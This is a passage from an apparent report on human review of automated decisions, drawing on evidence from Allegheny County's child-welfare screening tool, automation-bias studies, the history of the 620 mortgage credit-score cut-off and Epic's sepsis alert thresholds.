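People can also follow advice selectively. In three experiments in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that people did not defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert who gave the same advice. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the group concerned, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, which took place soon after a national scandal over an algorithm that had discriminated against parents claiming childcare benefits. The scandal may have made the civil servants more careful. If staff in an office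 do follow advice selectively, the office's overall override rate could look acceptable even though staff override the advice mainly for claimants they already favour.

Some of the best field evidence that staff can catch errors comes from the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers there decide whether to send a report of abuse or neglect for investigation, which is called "screening in" the report. Since August 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. As De-Arteaga and colleagues describe it, one model estimates the chance that the authorities will place a child outside the home, and another estimates the chance that someone will report the child again. The tool turns each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score for any child in the report.

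During the study period, a placement score of 18 or more for any child made the report a "mandatory screen-in", which a worker could screen out only with a supervisor's approval. If a report concerns two children with placement scores of 9 and 18, the worker sees a score of at least 18 and needs approval to screen it out. If the placement scores are 9 and 12 but one child scores 19 for the likelihood of another report, the worker sees a score of at least 19 but can screen the report out without approval.

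A technical fault then created something close to a natural experiment. Database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so the tool sometimes showed incorrect scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the correct scores and found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so they could often notice that a score was odd. Most of the errors were mild, however, so the study is weaker evidence of how staff respond to a badly wrong score.

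The county's figures also suggest that staff were using their judgement. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff agreed with 61% of the automatic screen-in flags between December 2016 and November 2018. They departed from the default in about four out of ten of these cases, which is far from de facto automation.

The county has since changed the rule. According to Allegheny County DHS (2024), a score of 18 to 20 in a household with a child under 16 now produces the label "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software preselects "screen in". A score of 1 to 12, when all the children are at least seven, produces "low-risk protocol" and preselects "screen out". Supervisors can override either default and regularly do. But the evidence from the faulty scores comes from the older design, in which screeners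 saw a number and the special rule only pushed towards investigation. The study would be worth repeating for reports labelled low-risk, because a wrong default there could close a report before anyone visits the family.

### Does a reviewer improve the result?

Even a reviewer who disagrees with the tool may not improve its decisions. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, by Sele and Chugunova on Oxford Law Blogs, summarises their experiment in which 292 students at ETH Zurich predicted how other people had done in a maths test. Participants could choose advice from a statistical model or from an equally accurate human. When they had to accept the advice unchanged, 66% chose the model, and the share rose by 7 percentage points when they could adjust it.

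The students' adjustments made the predictions less accurate, although the loss was not statistically significant for advice from the model. Recommendations with large errors most needed checking, but the students were less likely to adjust these than ones with small errors, and tended to make smaller changes when they did. Being able to intervene still made them more confident in their predictions and more willing to use the model. An organisation that introduces human review to reassure people may therefore succeed in that without making its decisions any safer.

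These were students guessing test scores from short profiles, and experts may do better. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. People with AI generally outperformed people without it, so the same result could be called a success or a failure depending on the comparison.

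Medical trials with language models have had similar results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to use conventional resources, either alone or with a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the physicians with the model had a median score of 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two later trials in which AI did improve physicians' work. In the first, on managing patients' care, the physicians with AI also took longer. In the second, by Everett and colleagues (2026), some physicians consulted the AI before forming an opinion and others afterwards. Physicians with AI did not reliably outperform AI alone in either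 trial.

In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians may well also have scored higher by accepting every answer CORA gave. Going by their figures, CORA was right on 87.5% of the 192 questions for which three physicians rated the citations. The physicians who could consult it scored 82.6% over the full set of questions. The comparison is rough because the question sets differ.

This evidence does not justify removing the doctors from hospitals. Before a case is written up, a person has examined the patient and decided which facts to include. The AI alone therefore relies on work it would not have done in a clinic, and the doctor has no chance to notice what the case description leaves out. Allegheny's screeners, by contrast, had information from the call that the score did not contain.

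### When an open gate is better than nominal review

Whether review reduces errors depends on how often the tool is wrong, as well as on the reviewer. Suppose a share w of the outputs are wrong. The reviewer corrects a share c of the wrong ones, and changes a share s of the right ones for the worse. Review then reduces the total number of errors only if

w × c > (1 − w) × s

If a tool is right 80% of the time and the reviewer corrects half its errors, review improves accuracy as long as the reviewer makes fewer than one in eight of its right outputs wrong. If the tool is right 95% of the time, that limit falls to about one in 38. A competent reviewer can easily exceed it, especially on forecasts, where a right output often looks wrong.

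With nominal review, c and s are both close to zero. The agency pays reviewers, but the decisions are almost the same as those the software would have made alone. The agency may also keep a low cut-off that suits real review. If it admitted that the decisions were automatic, it would have to raise the cut-off, test the gate on its own claims and explain how to appeal. Claimants can therefore be better off with an open gate than with nominal review, even when the model is the same.

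The case for acting on a model's advice without review is strongest when the agency soon learns whether its decisions were right, the model has all the information a reviewer would have, tests on recent cases show that it makes fewer costly errors than staff do, and mistakes are easy to reverse. Paying low-scoring claims automatically could meet these conditions if the agency audits a random sample of them. Honest claimants get their money sooner, and the audits show how much fraud the agency is missing.

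Refusing high-scoring claims is harder to justify. At the lower cut-off in the worked example, 980 of the 1,140 flagged claims were honest. Even a reviewer who decided by tossing a coin would help, restoring payment to about 490 honest people while letting about 80 fraudulent claims through. If every wrong decision counts as 19 units, the total for errors would fall from 19,380 units to 11,590. Paying every claim would bring the total far lower still, so removing the gate makes more sense than adding random review.

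Child welfare is a poor candidate for a gate even if the model is accurate on average. Screeners hear things on the phone that are not in the database, and a wrong decision can leave a child in danger or put a family through a needless investigation. The predictions are also hard to validate. One of the Allegheny models predicts placement outside the home, which the authorities decide, so it could be very accurate and still repeat their mistakes.

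Checking AI advice properly is expensive, and becomes more so as the AI improves. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from Knowledge at Wharton, summarises research by Bastani and Cachon, who argue that people who rarely find an error need more pay to keep looking. A rational manager might then rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable system that keeps staff alert. The argument is theoretical, but it explains why an organisation could let review decay without anyone being lazy or dishonest.

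A review band sends only the uncertain cases to people, which concentrates their attention where it is most useful but can also change how they decide. Jabbour and colleagues gave a second group of clinicians a version of the model that withheld its wrong predictions and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. This recovered some of the lost accuracy, but these clinicians left significantly more patients without a treatment they needed than clinicians working without AI did. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A deployer that plans a review band should therefore test its reviewers on the kind of cases they will receive, with the message they will see.

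### What makes people defer

Checking advice competes with other tasks for attention. Parasuraman and Manzey found that people monitor automation less closely when they have other work to do at the same time, as a caseworker with a queue normally does.

The evidence on time pressure is less consistent. Rosbach and colleagues imposed a time limit on half of their images. Under the limit, pathologists did not abandon correct answers more often, but they relied more on the AI, and when wrong advice misled them, their estimates were further from the truth. Earlier studies cited in the paper have mixed results on whether hurried people rely more or less on automation. A daily target of 60 claims probably encourages deference, but these results don't show how much.

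Inexperienced people defer more to advice, as the mammogram study showed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reviews research finding that people also defer more when they would find the advice hard to verify. If an agency replaces senior caseworkers with temporary staff, or moves the wage records to another system, its staff may therefore defer more even if the score and the rules stay the same.

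Fewer studies have looked at the effort of overriding advice, and none of the experiments above varied it directly. In Allegheny, staff departed from many flags even though they needed a supervisor's approval, but they could ask someone nearby, which takes much less effort than twenty minutes of writing under a daily target. Money can also affect how hard people look for a reason to disagree. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, had participants act as lenders with an AI that predicted default. When explanations showed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations.

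Making people accountable seems to make them more careful only if they feel accountable. Mosier and colleagues made some pilots formally accountable for their performance, and it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and made fewer errors, though careful pilots may simply be more likely to say they feel accountable. In Skitka's first experiment, students who thought the aid had taken over responsibility for a task tended to make more errors of both kinds. Putting a caseworker's name on every decision is unlikely to change much if the caseworker still thinks the computer is making it.

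A tool's record may have the strongest influence on whether people check its advice. Hospital staff learn to ignore alarms that are usually false, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on a system after seeing it repeat the same mistake. A good record makes people rely on a tool more. The radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, but a caseworker may see hundreds. If 1% of scores are wrong and the caseworker handles 60 claims a day, about three of the 300 scores they see each week will be wrong. Many of these errors will go unnoticed, because an honest claimant who loses a payment and doesn't appeal looks to the caseworker just like a fraudulent one.

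## How did a credit score of 620 become a cut-off?

The experiments above followed reviewers for hours or weeks, but American mortgage lenders have treated a credit score of 620 as a dividing line for about thirty years. The Fair Isaac Corporation, or FICO, calculates the score from a person's borrowing history, without considering income or savings. Nearly all scores fall between 500 and 800, and a higher score means a lower risk of missed payments.

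A score of 620 became important because of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, trace its history through the companies' letters, contracts and software. In 1995 Fannie Mae told lenders that borrowers scoring 620 or less were a very small share of the total but accounted for about half of eventual defaults.

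### From a letter to a formal minimum

In the same year, Freddie Mac asked lenders to match the depth of their review to the applicant's score.

| FICO score | Review that Freddie Mac asked for |
|---|---|
| Above 660 | Basic: confirm that the borrower is willing to repay |
| 620 to 660 | Comprehensive: examine every aspect of the credit history |
| Below 620 | Cautious: examine every aspect in particular detail |

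Lenders could still approve applicants at all three levels. But Freddie Mac said lenders should treat the lowest scores as "a strong indication" that the borrower was not willing enough to repay, unless there were extenuating circumstances. The underwriters who assessed these loan applications would therefore start the most detailed review half expecting to refuse.

Fannie Mae soon adopted the same cut-offs. It had been buying loans that passed its own rules but that Freddie Mac had already rejected. A buyer with a looser rule than its rival attracts the loans the rival turns away, so both have a reason to settle on the same number, even a rough one.

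In its 1997 guidance, Fannie Mae called the risk of default below 620 "very high", but it let underwriters approve applicants with these scores if other strengths made up for the risk. "We do not specify a minimum FICO Bureau Score," it added. A year later, Cassidy and Englestad wrote that Freddie Mac had "repeatedly advised lenders" not to see 620 as an absolute threshold, and that Fannie Mae kept telling lenders it would buy loans below that score. The companies probably had to repeat this because many lenders were already treating 620 as a limit.

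Lenders that sold loans to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac were bound by contract to follow the buyer's underwriting guidance, and a lender that broke the rules risked a lawsuit or the loss of its biggest customer. Fannie Mae stopped buying loans from New Century, a large subprime lender, in March 2007. Buyers also audited loans and could make a lender buy back any that broke the rules. An underwriter therefore had to document an approval at 610 well enough to pass an audit, which took much more work than an approval at 670.

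Software then applied the cut-off to every application. From the mid-1990s, most lenders ran applications through either Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter or Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector, which used figures such as the credit score, the loan amount relative to the property's value, and the borrower's debts relative to income. If the program returned "approve" or "accept", the lender usually made the loan without further review. If it returned "refer" or "caution", the lender could begin manual underwriting, in which an underwriter asked about savings, past payment problems and unusual income, and sometimes interviewed the applicant.

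Both programs estimated risk with a smooth formula, in which a score of 619 meant almost the same risk as a score of 620. But the designers added "overwrites", rules that changed the recommendation for certain categories of borrower, including those with scores below 620. As a result, a borrower at 620 was much more likely to get an "approve" than a similar borrower at 619. Neither program ever returned "reject", so the borrower at 619 could still get a loan, but only if the lender was willing to pay for a manual review.

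The cut-off also spread to "jumbo" loans, which were too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy. Lenders ran the same software on these loans, and private investors often required them to.

In 1997, Fannie Mae told lenders it had no minimum credit score. It introduced one in 2008, with exceptions for some manually underwritten loans. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025) records that the company removed Desktop Underwriter's minimum of 620 for new applications from 16 November 2025.

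By then, Desktop Underwriter did not use the score to estimate risk. Since 2000, it had calculated its own rating from the borrower's credit report. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates* explains that the company had used the minimum score to determine whether a borrower was eligible for a risk assessment. A borrower with a score of 619 therefore could not be assessed, however well the software's more sophisticated model might have rated them.

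The company expected the change to barely affect the number of approvals. Perhaps the model would have approved very few people below 620 anyway. Such people may also rarely apply, because lenders and brokers have told them for years that 620 is the limit. In that case, approvals would rise slowly as news of the change spread.

### Who still uses a minimum

Desktop Underwriter still has a cut-off. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025) describe the replacement for the 620 cut-off as a minimum credit risk standard based on the software's own assessment. This should be more accurate than a rule based on the score alone, since it uses more information about the borrower's circumstances. But borrowers can't look up Fannie Mae's assessment before applying, as they can with their credit scores.

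Freddie Mac dropped its minimum before Fannie Mae did (Mortgage Professional America, *Fannie Mae scraps minimum credit score for DU loans*), but other companies in the chain have their own minimums. Essent (2025), which sells the mortgage insurance that borrowers with small deposits usually need, lowered its minimum from 620 to 600 for loans that Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's software approves. Newrez, a lender that buys loans from smaller lenders, then adopted 600 for all conventional loans that need insurance, citing the insurers' rules (*Mortgage Insurance Minimum Credit Score Requirements*, 2026). Its competitor Pennymac dropped the minimum for standard Fannie Mae loans but kept 620 for RefiNow, a refinancing programme (*Fannie Mae Minimum Credit Score Updates*, 2025). A borrower with a score of 590 and a small deposit could now get the software's approval and still not get the loan.

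Fannie Mae also kept a minimum score for manual underwriting. *General Requirements for Credit Scores* (2026) sets it at 620 for most fixed-rate loans and 640 for most adjustable-rate loans. As a result, the software can now approve a borrower with a score of 610, but a human underwriter usually can't. This reverses the practice of the 1990s, when applications with scores below 620 went from the software to a person because a person could find good reasons to approve them. Fannie Mae will align the manual minimums for fixed-rate and adjustable-rate loans in February 2027, according to *Selling Policy Communications*.

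The 620 cut-off now applies to two different scores. In September 2026 Fannie Mae let all its approved lenders use VantageScore 4.0, a rival to FICO, and in November it extended this to manual underwriting. Its guide lists the same minimums for both scores, although a VantageScore of 620 may not represent the same risk as a FICO score of 620.

### Why a lender might want a cut-off

Bubb and Kaufman use a simple model to explain why a sensible lender would use cut-offs even though risk changes smoothly with the score. In the model, the score x is the share of borrowers with that score who would repay. The lender lends 1 unit and gets back R if the borrower repays and nothing otherwise. Before lending, it can pay a fixed cost c to investigate the applicant. The investigation identifies a future defaulter with probability s and never mistakes a good borrower for a defaulter.

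The lender has three choices for each applicant:

| Choice | Average profit per applicant |
|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 |
| Approve at once | Rx − 1 |
| Investigate, then approve anyone not exposed | Rx − [1 − (1 − x)s] − c |

In the last row, (1 − x)s is the share of applicants whom the investigation exposes, so the lender saves the money it would have lent them. Approving at once is at least as profitable as investigating if this saving is no larger than the cost, or (1 − x)s ≤ c. Rearranged, this gives the approval cut-off:

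x ≥ 1 − c/s

Investigating is at least as profitable as refusing if the profit in the last row is zero or more, which gives the refusal cut-off:

x ≥ (1 − s + c) / (R − s)

If the cost of investigation, c, is below (R − 1)s / R, the refusal cut-off is lower than the approval cut-off, with a review band between them.

Suppose a lender makes $1,000 loans that each return $1,250 if repaid, and a $25 investigation exposes half of future defaulters. Then R is 1.25, c is 0.025 and s is 0.5. The lender should refuse applicants with less than a 70% chance of repaying, approve those with at least 95%, and investigate the rest. At 95%, investigating 100 applicants costs $2,500 and saves the same amount by preventing an average of 2.5 defaults. At 70%, the $17,500 in interest from the 70 good borrowers just covers the $15,000 lost to 15 undetected defaulters and the $2,500 spent investigating all 100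 applicants.

The lender would need a single cut-off of 80% if it could not investigate applicants. The cost rule for thresholds gives the same figure. Investigating therefore lets the lender lend to some people it would otherwise have to refuse.

The fixed cost of an investigation makes the cut-off sharp. A manager can tell staff whether to interview an applicant, but can't easily tell them to look slightly harder at each lower score and then check that they did. Several kinds of investigation with different costs will produce several cut-offs, which fits the use of both 660 and 620. Bubb and Kaufman doubt that the real cut-offs were optimal, because the best score at which to start reviewing would depend on everything else in the application. They regard the cut-offs as imperfect but useful rules of thumb.

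In their model, 620 corresponds to the approval cut-off, the score above which investigating applicants is no longer worthwhile. The model therefore supports Freddie Mac's 1995 letter much better than it supports a minimum score. If the lender in the example used its approval cut-off as a minimum, it would refuse people with a 90% chance of repaying. It would have made $15,000 by investigating 100 of them and lending to those who passed.

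The model also predicts that defaults will jump at the approval cut-off. Just below 95%, the lender investigates applicants and approves 97.5% of them, and 2.6% of those borrowers default. Just above 95%, it approves everyone, and 5% default. Borrowers with slightly better scores default more often because the lender has not investigated them.

### Two explanations for the jump in defaults

Economists had already found a jump like this at 620 and explained it differently. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2007) studied securitisation, in which lenders sell their mortgages to be pooled into securities for investors. Critics blamed securitisation for the subprime crisis, arguing that a lender that will soon sell a loan has little reason to check the borrower carefully.

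Keys and colleagues examined more than a million subprime home loans from 2001 to 2006 that lenders had sold to private investors. They focused on low-documentation loans, for which borrowers gave little or no proof of income. About twice as many of these loans went to borrowers with scores just above 620 as to borrowers just below it. The loans just above 620 were also more likely to default within two years. The difference was about 0.5 to 1 percentage point, and the average default rate was 5%. Keys and colleagues argued that investors preferred loans above 620, so lenders expected to sell them easily and checked the borrowers less.

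Bubb and Kaufman accept that lenders checked less above 620, but they attribute this to instructions in the guidance and software lenders used. To test whether lenders were instead careless because loans above 620 were easier to sell, they used records that included loans the lenders had kept. If that were the cause, the share of loans sold should rise sharply at 620.

| Loans | Increase in number at 620 | Increase in default rate | Change in share sold |
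|---|---|---|---|
| Within the size limits, 2003–2007 | 36% | 3.3 points, from 23.2% | −0.6 points |
| Jumbo, 2003–2007 | 84% | 3.4 points, from 31.2% | +2.0 points |
| All sizes, January 2008 to June 2009 | 45% | 0.7 points, from 13.4% | +0.2 points |

Default here means falling at least 61 days behind on payments within three years (first two rows) or eighteen months (third row). The share of loans sold hardly changes at 620, except for a small rise among jumbo loans. Investors had almost stopped buying private mortgage securities by 2008, yet the cut-off remained. Bubb and Kaufman also found that, among loans lenders had kept, both the number of loans and the default rate rose at 620. By the earlier paper's reasoning, this would suggest that keeping loans makes lenders careless.

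In a 2010 reply, summarised by Bubb and Kaufman (2011) in *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules*, Keys and colleagues argued that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought loans in one market and private investors in another. Only the private investors used the 620 rule, and only for low-documentation loans, so combining the two markets hid the change in the share of loans sold. When Keys and colleagues separated the markets, they found jumps in sales and defaults only among private low-documentation loans.

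Bubb and Kaufman answered that the markets overlapped, since 18% of the loans within the size limits had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. They still found a jump in defaults among loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had bought, which contradicts the reply, and they could not explain the discrepancy. They also objected to studying only low-documentation loans, because the amount of proof a lender demands is part of how carefully it checks a borrower. Choosing loans by documentation therefore means choosing them by the result under study.

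The size of the rise in defaults is another problem for the securitisation theory. In the reply's data from a single lender, the share of loans sold rose by 1.7 percentage points at 620, from a base of over 90%, while the default rate rose by 10 percentage points from about 12%. Such a small change in the chance of selling a loan seems unlikely to nearly double defaults.

The two sides also disagree about laws against predatory lending that Georgia and New Jersey passed and soon weakened. Keys and colleagues treated these laws as a natural experiment because they made mortgages harder to sell. The jump in the number of loans at 620 shrank while the laws were in full force and grew again after they were weakened, which suggested that ease of sale caused the jump. Bubb and Kaufman pointed out that the laws also restricted risky loans directly, and that the share of loans sold did not fall in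 either state relative to neighbouring states.

Bubb and Kaufman have the better explanation for why lenders changed their behaviour at 620 in particular. They have documents showing that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac told lenders to do this, and the cut-off outlasted the private market that was supposed to have caused it. In the journal version, *Securitization and moral hazard* (2014), they conclude that credit score cut-offs can't be used to measure how securitisation affected lending. Securitisation may still have made lenders careless in ways that did not depend on the score.

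But their model explains only part of the jump. If investigation had removed only future defaulters, the rise in the default rate from 23.2% to 26.5% would imply about 4% more loans just above 620 than just below it. The actual difference was 36%. Assuming that similar numbers of people wanted loans on either side of 620, about two-thirds of the borrowers missing just below it would have kept up their payments. Some may have waited until their scores reached 620, and others may have given up when the lender asked for more documents. Some lenders probably refused others without a full review. Refusing the whole group could still have been profitable, since a third would have fallen behind, but Fannie Mae had asked lenders to judge each applicant individually.

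Both sides agree that lending changed abruptly at 620, and that the number came from guidance by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Keys and colleagues say this guidance set a "minimum threshold" in the mid-1990s, although Fannie Mae had told lenders in writing that it had no minimum.

### What loan officers still decide

German banks have built the review band into their software. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) describes how lenders in Germany handle consumer loans of up to about €1 million. It draws on a discussion with 13 experts and later interviews with 19, of whom 10 worked for lenders. The lender's system combines the bank's records with a credit agency's score, usually from Schufa, whose scores were the subject of a European court case on automated decisions. The system then shows the front-desk adviser a coloured light. Green means the adviser should generally approve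 the loan, and red means refusal. If the light is yellow, the application goes to a risk analyst, who looks at further information and decides largely independently of the system.

Staff can also override a green or red light, or bypass the system. One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment easily covered the gap, but the system recorded him as having no income. Another interviewee recalled a colleague who processed a home loan by hand for parents on parental leave. Züger and colleagues call this "special case handling" and argue that it should be recognized as a separate role for people in automated systems. It differs from the analyst's work on yellow lights because a person has to notice that the system's assessment is wrong, even though its confidence may be high.

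Discretion can also hurt applicants. An adviser to business customers complained that credit staff sometimes turned down a sound application because an earlier borrower in the same industry had defaulted. A researcher reported that some banks refuse a loan if an employee has a bad feeling about it, even when the figures look good, though this is more common with property loans.

Several interviewees insisted that people make the decisions, and the examples show that staff have real authority. But Züger and colleagues did not measure how often staff use it, and employees have an obvious reason to stress their own judgement. The interviews also revealed pressures that could make overrides rarer. Staff who fear serious consequences for a wrong decision may be less willing to depart from a recommendation, and bonuses can encourage either caution or more lending, depending on what they reward.

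Some staff also called the software AI and overestimated what it could do, although managers explained that it followed fairly simple rules that the bank's management had set. An adviser who believes that a red light comes from a sophisticated model may hesitate to override it, even though the light may come from a rule written without considering severance payments.

Overrides for unusual cases also depend on someone hearing about the applicant's circumstances. In a branch, an adviser can ask why a customer has no income this year. As one banking expert pointed out, an online form may have no box for an explanation. The man with the severance payment could therefore get a red light without anyone at the bank learning that he could afford the loan.

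## What happened when hospitals and insurers put clinical scores to work?

Hospitals have an advantage over online lenders because a nurse can look at the patient and notice what a score left out. But a hospital can dictate what staff must do when a score reaches a certain level, and an insurer can act on a score without seeing the patient.

### One sepsis score, many cut-offs

The best-documented clinical score is used to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs resemble those of many other illnesses. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. Karandeep Singh, who has co-written several studies of the model, explained in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals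 shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that in the original version, the score was the percentage chance of sepsis within the next six hours.

Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Many chose 5 or 6, so most alerts would be for patients who did not have sepsis. That can be sensible if staff respond to an alert only by checking the patient. A cut-off of 6% is right if missing a case is about 16 times as bad as an unnecessary check.

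Epic's sepsis scores were much less informative than the company had reported. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, and found sepsis in 7% of them. At a cut-off of 6, the model flagged 18% of patients but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases, and it raised no alert for 83% of patients without sepsis. NEJM Journal Watch noted that only 12% of its alerts were correct. Doctors had already given antibiotics to many of the correctly flagged patients. Of the 6,971 patients with alerts, 183, or about one in 38, had sepsis that staff had not treated promptly.

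Epic replied that the researchers had tested a "hypothetical configuration". Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that, according to the company, a low cut-off suits a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while a higher one suits attending physicians and nurses. Each health system therefore had to set thresholds for each type of user. Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have found those 183 patients staff might otherwise have missed.

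Epic was right that a cut-off should depend on who receives the alert. But 6 was within the range it recommended, and Michigan used 6 for its own inpatients. That cut-off missed two-thirds of the cases, and a higher one would have missed more. A higher cut-off does make a larger share of alerts correct, from 16% at a cut-off of 4 to 50% at a cut-off of 40, according to Epic figures that Aquino reported in *CAP Today*.

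Epic and the Michigan team also counted sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explained that Epic dated sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and removed scores that came after the intervention. The model scored 63% in their test, compared with 76–83% in Epic's, on a measure of how well it ranks patients, where 50% is no better than chance and 100% is perfect.

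Later research suggested that the model's predictions partly reflected doctors' own suspicions, because its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors order when they already suspect an infection. When researchers used only data from before patients received treatment or tests, the model did no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing* (2024). A nurse who sees both a doctor's order and a sepsis alert could reasonably take them as two separate signs of sepsis, even though the order may have helped trigger the alert.

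Emergency departments had similar problems. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to two county hospitals in Houston, where a score of 6 produced a pop-up on the doctor's or nurse's screen. Sensitivity was 14.7% for sepsis within six hours of an alert, and 7.6% of alerts were right by that standard. Over the whole hospital stay, sensitivity was 41.5%, and 31.4% of alerts were right.

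The 14.7% figure counts every sepsis case that never had an alert as missed, whenever the sepsis began, but leaves out cases where an alert came outside the six-hour window. The timing of the alerts is clearer evidence against the model. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

### A new model with a different scale

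Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had trained it locally (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). It outperformed the original at every site. To compare sites, the researchers found the cut-off at each one that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

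| Health system | Cut-off needed | Visits without sepsis that it flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 4% | 20% |

Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases if it used Emory's cut-off of 37, while Emory's staff would get many more false alarms if they used Michigan's cut-off of 14. MetroHealth had the fewest false alarms relative to its size, but a smaller share of its flags were correct than at Emory or in Oregon because fewer of its patients had sepsis, proportionally.

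A score in the new version also no longer represents a percentage chance. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, state that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. Using a standard method for balancing missed cases against false alarms, they arrived at a cut-off of 9, which caught 82% of cases, and 11% of its flags were correct. Epic suggests that hospitals evaluating the model start with a cut-off of 25, according to Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A hospital that replaced the original model but kept its old cut-off of 6 would be using a cut-off set for a different scale.

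Whether a sepsis alert counts as correct also depends on the definition of sepsis. Among the 198,494 hospital visits that Dutta and colleagues studied, 2.9% involved sepsis under the definition common in research, but only 1.2% did under a version of the definition Medicare uses to assess hospital quality.

Even a well-chosen cut-off can give staff more false alerts for every true one than its test results suggest. Tuttle and colleagues tested a version of a sepsis score that had not been trained locally at three hospitals near Boston. When they counted each hospital stay once, they found six false alerts for every true one. But nurses receive alerts one at a time and need to know whether the patient will develop sepsis soon. When the researchers checked the scores hour by hour and asked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, they found 24 false alerts for every true one.

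Hospitals often let staff mute an alert for some hours, which reduces interruptions but can also hide a useful warning. In the same study, muting alerts for eight hours after each alert left the model barely better than chance at ranking patients. The researchers suggest that patients who develop sepsis often have an early false alert, so muting silences the later, correct one.

These differences also occur in tools for conditions other than sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's prediction tools were less accurate in use than the company had reported, and that results varied widely between hospitals. Epic told Vaidya, a health technology journalist, that most of the studies it reviewed concerned older models and that the company already advises customers to validate and customise their tools. That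 advice leaves much of the testing to hospitals, some of which lack the staff to do it.

### COVID-19 and a cut-off that stayed the same

The effect of a fixed cut-off can change quickly, as it did at the start of the pandemic. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021), Wong, Cao and colleagues applied a cut-off of 6 to scores from the original model, with at most one alert per patient per day.

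| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 24 hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The number of patients fell by 35% while the number of alerts rose by 43%. If the share of patients with an alert had stayed the same, the hospitals would have had about 620 alerts a day, fewer than half the actual number, which reached 1,504 two weeks later.

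Part of the rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more likely to reach a score of 6. The model may also have become less accurate, because COVID-19 produced combinations of symptoms and test results that were rare in the data used to develop it. The study did not measure accuracy, so its results can't separate these explanations. More alerts could have been appropriate if more patients were in danger, though hospitals had designed their responses to alerts mainly for bacterial sepsis.

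Nurses still had to respond to the alerts during exceptionally busy weeks. Nurses at Michigan reported far too many alerts, and the hospital paused the system in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. Pausing it was fairly easy because the alerts supplemented ordinary care. If the score had determined who got an intensive care bed, the hospital would have needed another way to allocate beds before switching it off.

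### From ignored alerts to compulsory steps

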